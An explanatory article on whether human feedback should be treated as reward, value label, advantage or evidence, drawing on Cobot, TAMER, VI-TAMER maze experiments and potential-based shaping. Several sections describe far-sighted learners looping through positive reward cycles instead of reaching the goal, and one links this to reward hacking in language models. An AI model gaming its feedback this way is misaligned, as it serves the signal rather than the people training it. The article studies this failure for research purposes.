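# Is human feedback a reward to maximize or evidence about what the human wants?

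## Four ways to read a human signal

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person's reactions to a machine's behavior change what the machine does next. The person may praise, scold, correct, or pick the better of two attempts. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child. Researchers have since trained chat-room programs, robots and game players this way, and the method is now a standard step in making language models such as those behind ChatGPT. In every case the designer has to decide what the person's signal means to the machine, and designers have made different choices.

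A dog starts on the first of three tiles that lead to a house. To get home, it must cross the tiles in order and go through the door, which ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task). On tile 1 it can only step forward; on tiles 2 and 3 it can also step back. The trainer gives +1 for each step toward the house, including the step through the door, and −0.5 for each step back. This example simplifies a task from *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), in which volunteers trained a virtual dog to reach a house by a path around a garden. The dog represents any learning program. It observes only the tile, the step and the number that follows. What should it conclude from the numbers?

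A learner could treat human signals as a reward and look for the behavior that brings in the largest total over time. It could treat each signal as a label on the value of the step just taken. If going forward from tile 2 rates +1 and going back rates −0.5, the learner picks forward without summing ratings over time. It could treat the signals as advice, so that a plus means "do that here" and a minus means "don't", whatever their size. Or it could treat them as evidence and try to infer what the trainer wants from the trainer's reactions to what the dog did. The trainer may want the dog to be indoors, or to keep to the path, or to do something the trainer has had no occasion to signal yet.

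Working systems exist for each of these. Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, an agent in a text-based virtual world. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobot added its users' rewards and punishments to the reward from its environment and maximized the sum. Knox and Stone's TAMER framework learns to predict the trainer's rating of each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. In Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping, "right" and "wrong" labels directly raise or lower the chance of choosing an action. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the evidence reading its most general form. It treats even a reward function that a programmer writes by hand as only information about what the programmer intended, and it treats pushing a robot away or switching it off as the same kind of information.

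The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Najar and Chetouani sort methods by where the human signal enters the learning process, and they place the algorithm of Griffith and colleagues among methods that act on the choice of action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), places the same algorithm under "feedback as reward". The first label fits better, since the algorithm counts how often the trainer approved of an action and never sums approval over time. This disagreement between two careful surveys is a reason to check what a method calculates before trusting its label.

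### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Comparing the readings takes some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error which behavior earns the most reward. A *state* is the situation the learner is in, here the tile under the dog. An *action* is something it can do there. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or how probable to make each one: "always step forward" is a policy, and so is "step forward nine times in ten". The policy that the trainer is trying to teach is the *target policy*. A *reward* is the number received at one step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, in which later ones usually count for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1:

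return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the learner counts the trainer's numbers as rewards, a dog that walks straight home has a return of 1 + γ + γ². That is 3 if γ is 1 and 1.75 if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0, the return is 1 because only the next number matters.

Return belongs to a whole course of behavior, and a learner has to choose one action at a time. Two further quantities bridge the gap. The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect from state s when the learner follows its policy from there on. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the action leads for certain to a next state s′, then

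Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′)

The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in that state.

For example, suppose the dog is on tile 2, γ is 0.5, and its policy is always to walk forward. Following the policy earns 1 now and another 1 a step later, which counts half, so V is 1.5. If the dog steps back once and then resumes its policy, it receives −0.5 and lands on tile 1, from which the policy earns 1.75. The action value of stepping back is therefore −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.375. This is positive even though the trainer scolded, because the dog still gets home afterwards. The advantage of stepping back is 0.375 − 1.5 = −1.125, which is negative because walking forward would have been better.

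So a single backward step has a reward of −0.5, an action value of 0.375 and an advantage of −1.125. Much of the dispute over human feedback is about which of these quantities a person's signal resembles. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers typically equate feedback with a quantity of this sort, and that each choice leads to a different learning method. The advantage depends on what the learner already does, so a step forward has a larger advantage for a dog that dithers than for one that never does.

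The evidence reading needs one more tool. *Bayes' rule* says how far a belief should move after an observation:

P(goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal)

The learner multiplies each goal's old probability by the chance that a person with that goal would have given the signal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the trainer wants the dog indoors or wants it to get some exercise on the path. Suppose also that a trainer who wants the dog indoors would scold a backward step nine times in ten, and a trainer who wants it to exercise would do so only two times in ten. After one scolding for a backward step, the probability that the trainer wants the dog indoors rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

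The learner's inference there depended on the "nine in ten" and "two in ten" figures. These come from the learner's *human model* (its assumption about how a person with a given goal produces signals), not from the trainer. Jeon and colleagues assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones but don't always pick the best. A learner can also keep acting while it is still unsure which of several goals the person has, which theorists study as an assistance game.

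A dog's trainer watches every step, but few people would do that for a large system. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning can need millions of samples to find a good policy. Engineers therefore often fit a *reward model*, a function trained on human feedback that scores behavior in the human's place, and train the learner on its scores. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The feedback is usually a comparison. In an influential version from 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. According to Zhang and colleagues, the number of judgments needed could be as low as 1% of the number of actions the learner took. With a language model, people compare two pieces of text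 that it has written. Comparisons are now so common that many people use RLHF to mean only learning from preferences. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, want to change this because people can express what they mean in many other ways.

### What the trainer means, what the algorithm computes, what the system pursues

The question "Is the trainer's +1 a reward?" can be about the trainer, the learning algorithm, or the dog after training. People arguing about human feedback often shift from one of these meanings to another.

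What the trainer means is a psychological question that experiments can settle. The trainer may intend the +1 as a reward, as "correct", or as "better than last time". The last is plausible. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had people train a virtual dog and found that trainers tended to praise a step if the dog had behaved badly before and criticize the same step if it had behaved well.

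Designers can be wrong about what their algorithm computes, and their code can embody a reading of human feedback that nobody chose. The term "reward model" presupposes that the function fitted to people's choices is a reward function. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that it often is something else. If people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available, the usual fitting procedure approximates the advantage under the best possible policy. Knox and colleagues add that the common way of training chat models learns a function from a conversation of many turns and then uses it as if each reply stood alone, which in effect sets the discount factor γ to 0.

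Answering the first two questions does not settle the third, which is what the trained system ends up pursuing. Suppose two dogs have both learned to walk straight home and received identical signals on the way, so their training records cannot be used to tell them apart. The first dog follows a fixed table with the entry "forward" for each tile. Nothing in the table refers to praise, so this dog will go home whether or not the trainer is watching. The second dog predicts the trainer's signals, keeps updating its predictions, and uses them to plan a new route each day. If the trainer stops giving signals, the predictions will fall to zero and this dog will have no reason to go home.

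Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) make a similar distinction for human learners in *Social is special*. They describe a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading his work, because he has come to like them himself. Someone who wrote them only for the praise would drift back to old habits. This is a conceptual argument about people, who interpret praise using a lifetime of social understanding, and it does not measure what a trained machine pursues. It does show why "the algorithm maximized reward" and "the system wants reward" are different claims that need separate evidence.

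### Why the choice matters in practice

In the simplest tasks, both readings lead to the same behavior. If the whole lesson is to press one lever once, a learner that wants the treat and a learner that takes the treat to mean "correct" will both press the lever. Ho and colleagues noted in their 2015 paper that the two also behave alike over many steps if the discount factor γ is 0, because a learner that ignores all later signals considers only the immediate one. The two learners can behave differently once one step leads to another and later signals count.

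*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a later study by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, tested six learning programs on the path-and-garden task. Four of them maximized the feedback as reward, and two used it to infer which policy the teacher had in mind. The researchers first ran simulated teachers, a thousand for each program, with two fixed patterns of feedback. One pattern acted as a set of incentives, with a large reward for entering the house by the path and moderate punishments for walking backward or into the garden. All six programs learned the task from it. The other pattern marked correct steps, with a moderate reward for each good move, a large one at the door, and a moderate punishment for anything else. It worked mainly for the two programs that inferred a policy. The reward maximizers could get more reward by repeating positive cycles,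 which are loops that return to their starting point with a net gain.

When 180 people replaced the simulated teachers, they taught the whole task to both inferring programs but to none of the four maximizers, although the maximizers did learn to stay on the path. The maximizers were capable of learning the task, since in the simulations they learned it from a teacher who gave rewards with a maximizer in mind. They failed with people because the feedback people gave didn't match how the programs were built to interpret it.

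Zhang and colleagues draw the same lesson from tests with artificial feedback, in which a method's success depended critically on whether the feedback was the type the method assumed. They also warn that the type can vary with the task and the trainer. Some trainers mostly reward and let mistakes pass, others mostly punish, and some hardly respond. They describe a study by Cederborg and colleagues in which trainers were told that saying nothing would count as approval, or else as disapproval, and the learner had to interpret silence accordingly to perform well.

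## Feedback as a reward to maximize

The most direct way to use a trainer's +1 is to give it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward. These algorithms work the same way whether the number comes from a game score, a sensor or a person pressing a key, so a designer can use an existing one. The designer also doesn't need a theory of when people praise or scold, because the learner only has to find behavior that brings in more reward.

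The best argument for this reading is that the learner may outperform its trainer. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, consider a reward of −1 for every step except the one that reaches the goal, which gets 0. These rewards specify the goal but not how to reach it. A learner with a discount factor (γ) of 1 will look for the shortest route, which may be one the trainer never noticed. If something later blocks that route, the learner can use the same rewards to plan another. A learner with γ at 0 gets no guidance from these rewards until it is one step from the goal, so its trainer has to rate every move along the way, which Knox and Stone describe as forcing the trainer to micromanage.

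### Cobot and the prosthetic arm

Cobot operated in LambdaMOO, a virtual world where people talk, move between rooms and act out gestures by typing. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Any user could type "reward" or "punish", and the program also counted gestures such as hugging and spanking as weaker signals. In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues mention no other reward. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* says that Cobot added these signals to a reward from its environment, which seems to be wrong. Cobot learned separate values for each user and blended the resulting policies according to who was in the room, which kept one user who gave a lot of feedback from deciding how it behaved for everyone else.

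Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions of this kind and received feedback on 3,171 of them, from 254 users. Most users lost interest quickly. 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for the typical user Cobot's choices stayed close to random. A few were more persistent. One, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. The policy Cobot learned for User M chose a roll call 99% of the time, and Cobot's behavior shifted strongly toward roll calls whenever User M came in.

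But Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months, including for User M. Isbell and colleagues attributed this to users growing bored with things they had liked at first, and to satisfied users no longer bothering to respond. The second reason is a problem for treating feedback as a reward to maximize. If satisfied people stop responding, a learner that maximizes their feedback has an incentive to keep them responding, which is different from keeping them satisfied. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was an inadequate measure of success in this setting, and they judged Cobot by whether its policies matched what its users had rewarded.

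The second early success came from medicine. A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that responds to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and setting one up usually takes repeated calibration by specialists. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues tried to replace some of that work with approval and disapproval. They recorded muscle signals from the arm of an able-bodied volunteer who reached, relaxed and pulled back on cue. A program had to turn the recordings into wrist and elbow movements of a simulated arm. The trainer saw the arm's current position with the desired one drawn over it, and could press one key for +0.5, another for −0.5, or neither for 0.

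The program used a standard *actor-critic* method, in which an actor chooses the joint speeds and a critic predicts the return. The actor shifts toward choices that turn out better than the critic predicted. With less than ten minutes of a person's attention, the program learned to keep both joints near their targets most of the time, including on muscle recordings from a different day. The trainer never had to explain which muscle signal should produce which movement. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) later extended the method to cases where one person controls the arm and gives the rewards at the same time.

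Pilarski and colleagues warn that the method needs consistent feedback. The program explores more when its predictions fail, so a trainer who becomes erratic can spoil a policy that was already good. Their learner also discounted future rewards steeply, even with γ set to 0.99, because each step lasted only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was 200 steps away, so it counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of an immediate one.

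Other designers had also made their agents short-sighted when the agents learned from human reward. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors (γ) from earlier work, writing to some of the researchers for unpublished values. They found 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 and 0.9 in other projects, and 0 for their own TAMER, which considers only the next signal. When programmers write the reward function themselves, γ is rarely below 0.9. Nobody had remarked on this pattern or explained it.

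### Why the dog stays outside

The dog on the three tiles, with its +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, shows what can go wrong with a far-sighted learner. With γ at 0.9, a dog that walks straight in has a return of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

Suppose that the dog instead walks to tile 2 and then goes back and forth between tiles 2 and 3 forever. Each round trip from tile 2 earns +1 and then −0.5, which is worth 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when the trip begins. The next trip begins two steps later and so counts 0.81 times as much. All the trips together are worth 0.55 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.89. Counting the first step from tile 1, the return is

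1 + 0.9 × 2.89 ≈ 3.6

The dog gets more total reward by never going home. It has understood the numbers correctly, and the trainer scolded every backward step, but each scolding subtracts less than the praise for making up the lost ground adds.

On tile 3, the dog can enter the house for a reward of 1, or it can step back, return and then enter, for −0.5 + γ + γ². The detour gives more reward than entering directly if γ + γ² is more than 1.5, which means γ is above about 0.82. After the detour, the dog is back on tile 3 with the same choice, so if the detour was worthwhile once, it is worth repeating.

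A trainer might try to solve the problem with a larger reward at the door. To get the dog inside, that reward has to exceed (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²), and the amount climbs steeply as γ approaches 1:

| Discount factor | Return for walking straight in | Return for shuttling forever | Door reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | more than 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 2.33 | more than 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 3.61 | more than 2.1 |
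| 0.99 | 2.97 | 26.1 | more than 24.6 |
| 1 | 3 | unlimited | no amount is enough |

The dog's shuttling is a positive cycle. Knox and Stone call the resulting failure the "positive circuits problem" and first described it in a shorter 2012 paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Programmers had already run into such loops without a human trainer. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a destination. When they rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalize it for riding away, it rode in circles.

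### Which extra rewards are safe

The bicycle reward was an example of *shaping*, which means adding rewards for progress to a task whose real reward comes only at the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when shaping is safe. The designer first assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be thought of as its height on a hill. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ must then be

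F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best. The reason is that nearly everything cancels when the learner adds the rewards up. Over the first two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the extra return is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state's potential cancels. If the run continues, the first term shrinks toward 0, or becomes 0 when the episode ends in a state with potential 0. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

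Ng and colleagues also proved that if the extra reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. Someone who knows the environment may be able to use other forms without changing which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies for a given task.

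The theorem shows how much scolding would have been enough for the dog. If the potential is minus the number of steps left, it is −3, −2 and −1 on the three tiles and 0 in the house. With γ at 0.9, the formula gives 1.2, 1.1 and 1 for the three forward steps, −0.8 for stepping back from tile 3, and −0.7 for stepping back from tile 2. The forward rewards are close to what the trainer gave, but the scolding is harsher. Walking straight in now returns 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3, and shuttling forever also returns exactly 3. The dog therefore gains nothing by shuttling, and any additional reward for being home, however small, will bring it inside.

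The tie between the two also shows a limit of the theorem, which covers only rewards added to a task that another reward already defines. Cobot and the dog have no such underlying reward, since the trainer's signals are all they get. If those signals fitted the formula exactly, all behavior would be equally good and a reward maximizer would learn nothing. Human feedback therefore has to depart from the formula somewhere to convey a goal, and the question is whether people's departures favor the goal or loops.

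*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested potential-based rewards on a humanoid robot and found that they barely sped up learning, but that getting their size wrong did much less harm than with ordinary shaping rewards. A programmer can check a reward formula for loops that an agent could repeat to collect reward, but a person who trains an agent by pressing one key for praise and another for scolding has no formula to check. With γ at 1, potential-based praise and scolding must cancel exactly around every loop, so a trainer who praises an agent for approaching a place would have to scold it by the same total amount as it returns to where it started. A trainer who praises generously and scolds mildly will break that condition without noticing.

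### What trainers did in the experiments

Most trainers do give more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners, 27 on the game Tetris and 19 on *mountain car*, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of the 46, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris learners that cleared fewer than ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment. Thomaz and Breazeal had found the same pattern in an earlier study.

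To test how the tilt affects a far-sighted learner, Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each of the 19 mountain-car trainers' records. They then had a standard algorithm maximize each model's output at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, for 4,000 attempts at the hill of at most 400 steps each.

At the end of training with γ = 1, the car never reached the top with any of the 19 reward models, which is the worst possible performance. With γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. For all 19 models, the car collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the algorithm had not failed to maximize. Many of the cars drove well early in training and then got worse as they learned more about the reward. Knox and Stone watched cars trained on five of the models, and each was looping through the same states.

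Knox and Stone raise an objection to this experiment. The 19 people had been training a learner that maximized only the next signal, and they may have adapted their feedback to it. If they had seen the car begin to circle, they could have started punishing it. In Knox and Stone's next experiment, people trained far-sighted learners live.

For this they built an algorithm called VI-TAMER. One part of it continually refits a model R̂(s, a) of the trainer's reward. A second part, *value iteration*, uses the model to work out how good each state is in the long run. It goes through all the states again and again, and in each one it applies the update

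V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

The learner then took the action with the largest value. The task was a small maze, and the learner went through all 30 squares about 40 times between moves. It therefore behaved almost optimally for whatever the trainer had rewarded so far, so any remaining mistakes had to come from the objective.

Knox and Stone recruited volunteers online and asked them to teach a small green robot to find water as fast as possible, by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each volunteer's robot learned with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and the session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After removing incomplete and unusable sessions, Knox and Stone had 42 left.

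Success fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), as was the difference between 0 and 0.9, but not between 0 and 0.7. With only seven to ten people in each group, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The cause is clearer, because the maze was small enough for Knox and Stone to search each trainer's reward model for loops with positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. Those 35 learners would never have gone to the water if they had maximized the undiscounted total reward.

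The volunteers did adapt, as the objection had predicted. With the discount factor γ at 0.99 or 1, most of them gave more punishment than reward, and a trainer in the 0.9 group wrote afterwards that the robot hardly reacted to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still left a positive cycle. The trainers who left none had all given less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment. Positive cycles explain why the learners that never found the water had received a larger share of praise than the others trained at the same discount factor.

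### Making the goal worth reaching

The defense of the reward reading is that these experiments penalized the learner for succeeding. The episode ends when the dog goes through the door, so the dog gets no more praise. A dog that has been getting +1 for most of what it does can therefore collect more reward by staying outside.

One way around this is to allow only negative rewards, so that the learner does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Knox and Stone rejected it because it works only if every ending is good. A driving program trained this way might learn to crash quickly rather than make a long, safe trip. They instead made the task *continuing*. When the robot reaches the water, it reappears at the start and carries on, and the algorithm counts the reward that follows as a result of reaching the water.

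The change reverses the dog's preference. If going through the door puts the dog back on tile 1, then a dog that always walks forward gets +1 at every step. With γ at 0.9, its discounted return is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 3.6 for shuttling. The change also stops a trainer's general cheerfulness from affecting which policy is best. If a trainer adds the same bonus c to every signal, every policy in a continuing task gains c / (1 − γ). In a task that ends, the bonus favors policies that take longer.

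Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 usable sessions. Learners now did well at every discount factor below 1, and those with γ at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Praise was no longer associated with failure, and at discount factors up to 0.9 the more successful learners received proportionally more praise. Knox and Stone describe this as the first success of a far-sighted learner with live human reward, since the prosthetic arm's γ of 0.99 corresponded to only about a second of future reward.

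They then tested whether far-sighted learners had learned the goal as well as the route, as promised. They started each learner that had already reached the water five times from each of ten squares off the shortest path. With γ at 0.99, 18 of the 19 learners found the water from all ten. This could partly reflect how much of the maze each learner had happened to see in training. In a harder test, they blocked the shortest path just before the goal. With γ at 0.99, 9 of 19 learners found another way round, compared with one of the 14 at 0.9, one of the 12 at 1, and none at discount factors below 0.9.

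This is evidence for the strongest claim of the reward reading, but the maze was very small and half of the best group failed the harder test. A high discount factor lets feedback convey a goal but doesn't guarantee that it will. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer who gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one conveys only a route, whatever the discount factor, and many of their volunteers said they had trained in roughly that way.

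### When the learner can't consider every state

VI-TAMER could update every square in the maze 40 times per move because there were only 30 squares. No program can do that in a large task, and most algorithms mostly update states near the learner's current one. Knox and Stone built a version with this *local bias*. Before each move, it simulated many possible 40-step paths from its current square and updated only the squares on them.

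This learner did poorly even on the continuing task. It typically took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER on the same task, and was much less likely to reach the water ten times before the session ended. Knox and Stone again attribute this to generous praise. All squares begin with a value of 0, and praise raises the values of the squares near the learner above those of unexplored squares. The learner therefore stays where it is and collects more praise, and the trainer can't reward moves near the water because the learner never makes them.

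Starting every square with a high value would push the learner to explore, but the learner would also ignore the trainer's feedback for a long time, which Knox and Stone expected people to find exhausting. There was a similar limit in mountain car. With a locally biased algorithm, making the task continuing helped at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 up, but performance still dropped once γ passed 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

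A last experiment added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. Falling in counted as failure, so punishing everything would no longer get the robot to the water. VI-TAMER with a continuing task again did best. But when episodes ended, the locally biased learner reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER did. Knox and Stone suspect that the locally biased learner was too poor a maximizer to find the positive cycles that trapped VI-TAMER. The stronger optimizer did worse because it was better at pursuing the wrong objective, a pattern now familiar in language models as reward hacking.

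Knox and Stone advised designers to make the learner short-sighted or the task continuing. For practical use they recommended a short-sighted learner, since most real tasks have too many states for a program to consider them all, and they left far-sighted learning to further research. Designers who follow that recommendation give up, at least for now, a learner that finds its own way to the goal.

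## Feedback as a label on the value of an action

A short-sighted learner makes sense if the trainer has already looked ahead. Someone who praises the dog for stepping onto tile 3 knows that the door comes next, and may take this into account when giving praise. In that case, the praise labels the step with its long-run value, and a learner that also adds up future feedback counts the same future twice. It should instead pick the action with the best label.

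In reinforcement learning terms, this reading treats the signal as an action value Q instead of a reward r. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") on this reading. They began from a standard problem called *credit assignment*. A game's score may arrive long after the move that earned it, so a program has to work out which move deserves the credit. An attentive trainer can judge a move by its likely consequences and respond almost at once, so the learner only has to look back a moment to find the move being judged.

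### How TAMER works

Even a moment can be too long. In Tetris, the learner placed less than one piece per second, so a key press clearly belonged to the last piece. In mountain car, it acted about every 150 milliseconds, and several actions went by before anyone could react. TAMER deals with this by assuming a probability distribution f for the trainer's reaction time. Each recent action gets a share of the signal equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

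credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the interval in which that action was on the screen

For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The action before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

TAMER then fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's signal for each action in each state. This is *supervised learning*, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. TAMER compares the model's prediction for the credited actions with the trainer's signal h, then adjusts the model to move the prediction slightly toward h. If the trainer gives no signal, TAMER leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or may have been satisfied with the result and stopped training.

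Finally, the learner chooses the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Unlike most reinforcement learners, the learner doesn't take random actions to see what happens. Knox and Stone found that it usually didn't need to. If the trainer keeps scolding a bad action, the learner's prediction for that action eventually falls below its prediction for another, and it tries the other one. Exploration therefore depends on criticism, and a trainer who praises a mediocre action gives the learner no reason to try anything else.

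Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, their learners cleared about 66 lines per game on average, when the other methods in the comparison had barely started to learn. Some of those methods did much better after many more games, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. In mountain car, learners trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned standard algorithm for the first five attempts and then performed about as well. Human labels made learning faster in these tests but did not raise the final level of play. The trainers didn't need technical knowledge, since in mountain car the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

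### What the dog learns and what the trainer has to do

TAMER gets the dog home because a step forward always has the better label. It never adds the praise for coming back to the scolding for leaving, so it doesn't repeat the positive cycle that kept the far-sighted dog outside. The end of praise at the door doesn't affect its choices either.

This works even if the trainer's numbers aren't accurate action values. Suppose getting home is worth 1, nothing else matters, and γ is 0.9. On tile 3, the best possible future after a step forward is worth 1. After a step back it is worth 0.81, because the dog can still turn round and go home. A trainer who reported exact action values would therefore praise both steps, and praise the forward one slightly more. Real trainers scold a step back. TAMER chooses the step forward with either set of numbers, since Knox and Stone require only that the model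 rank the actions in each state as the trainer's signals do.

Knox and Stone point out that TAMER's model is both a reward function and an action-value function, because the algorithm considers only the next signal. Surveys can therefore correctly describe the algorithm in different ways. Zhang and colleagues list it under "feedback as value", while *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it reward replacement, because the learner maximizes predicted human signals in place of a task reward. The 2026 survey describes this family's central theoretical contribution as the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

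The simplification helps designers a lot because supervised learning is more mature than reinforcement learning and has better-understood tools for choosing and checking a model. But the trainer, rather than the learner, now has to know which action is best in the long run, and has to teach it wherever the learner might go wrong. In the mountain car task, for example, the car must sometimes drive away from the goal to gather speed, so a trainer who praises only movement toward the goal will teach it to get stuck.

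The learner also never finds out what the steps were for. If someone blocks tile 3 and opens a side gate, the dog's table of labels still rates "forward" highest, and it contains nothing about a house. A good model can extend its labels to similar situations. The Tetris model, for example, scored features of the board, so it could rate boards no trainer had seen. But a model can't work out a new route to a goal it doesn't represent. This fits the blocked-maze test, in which no short-sighted learner found another route.

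### Whether the label stays the same

Under TAMER, the same action in the same state should get the same label throughout training. Researchers write this fixed label as Q\*, the action's value under the best policy. Knox and Stone already doubted that people would label so consistently. They called the trainer's standard "a moving target" and expected trainers to demand more as the learner improved, though they had not tested this. They therefore chose methods that keep updating the model as new signals come in.

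MacGlashan and colleagues tested it in the 2017 virtual-dog experiment. Online volunteers had to teach a dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each volunteer that earlier training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight over the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the volunteer gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

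Everyone watched three walks. The program fixed the dog's behavior in advance, so nothing the volunteers did could change it. In the first two walks, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, it was always alright. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that third walk, which was the same step in all three groups:

| Behavior in the first two walks | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
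|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

If people labeled the step by its fixed value, the three rows would be about the same, but the sign of the feedback changed. The group that had seen a bad dog differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but fatigue could also explain that. It doesn't explain why people would praise a step after bad behavior and punish it after good behavior. Feedback that changes with what the learner already does is called *policy-dependent*.

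### Why an advantage fades and changes sign

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's signals resemble the advantage (Q − V), and showed that this predicts both the fading of praise and the change of sign. Suppose a learner has three actions in some state, a poor one worth 0, a decent one worth 5 and the best one worth 10. Suppose also that it behaves perfectly everywhere else and doesn't return to this state, so these values stay fixed while its policy here improves. V is the average of the three values, weighted by how often the learner picks each action.

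| What the learner does here | V | Advantage of the poor action | Advantage of the decent action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the poor action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Poor and decent equally often | 2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| Always the decent action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Decent and best equally often | 7.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

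The decent action is worth 5 throughout. At first it earns praise of +5, because it is better than what the learner usually does. If the learner takes it with probability p and the poor action otherwise, V is 5p and the praise shrinks to 5 − 5p, reaching 0 when the learner always takes the decent action. Once the learner starts to choose the best action, the decent one falls below average and earns criticism. Praise for the best action also falls to 0 once the learner always takes it, so a trainer who gives advantages eventually stops giving feedback.

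Professional animal trainers learn to do much the same on purpose. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, they reduce praise as a behavior becomes established, vary it with the size of the improvement, and reward rough attempts that they will later punish. MacGlashan and colleagues note that reducing praise over time also has a practical benefit for machines, because it removes the need for a separate training phase.

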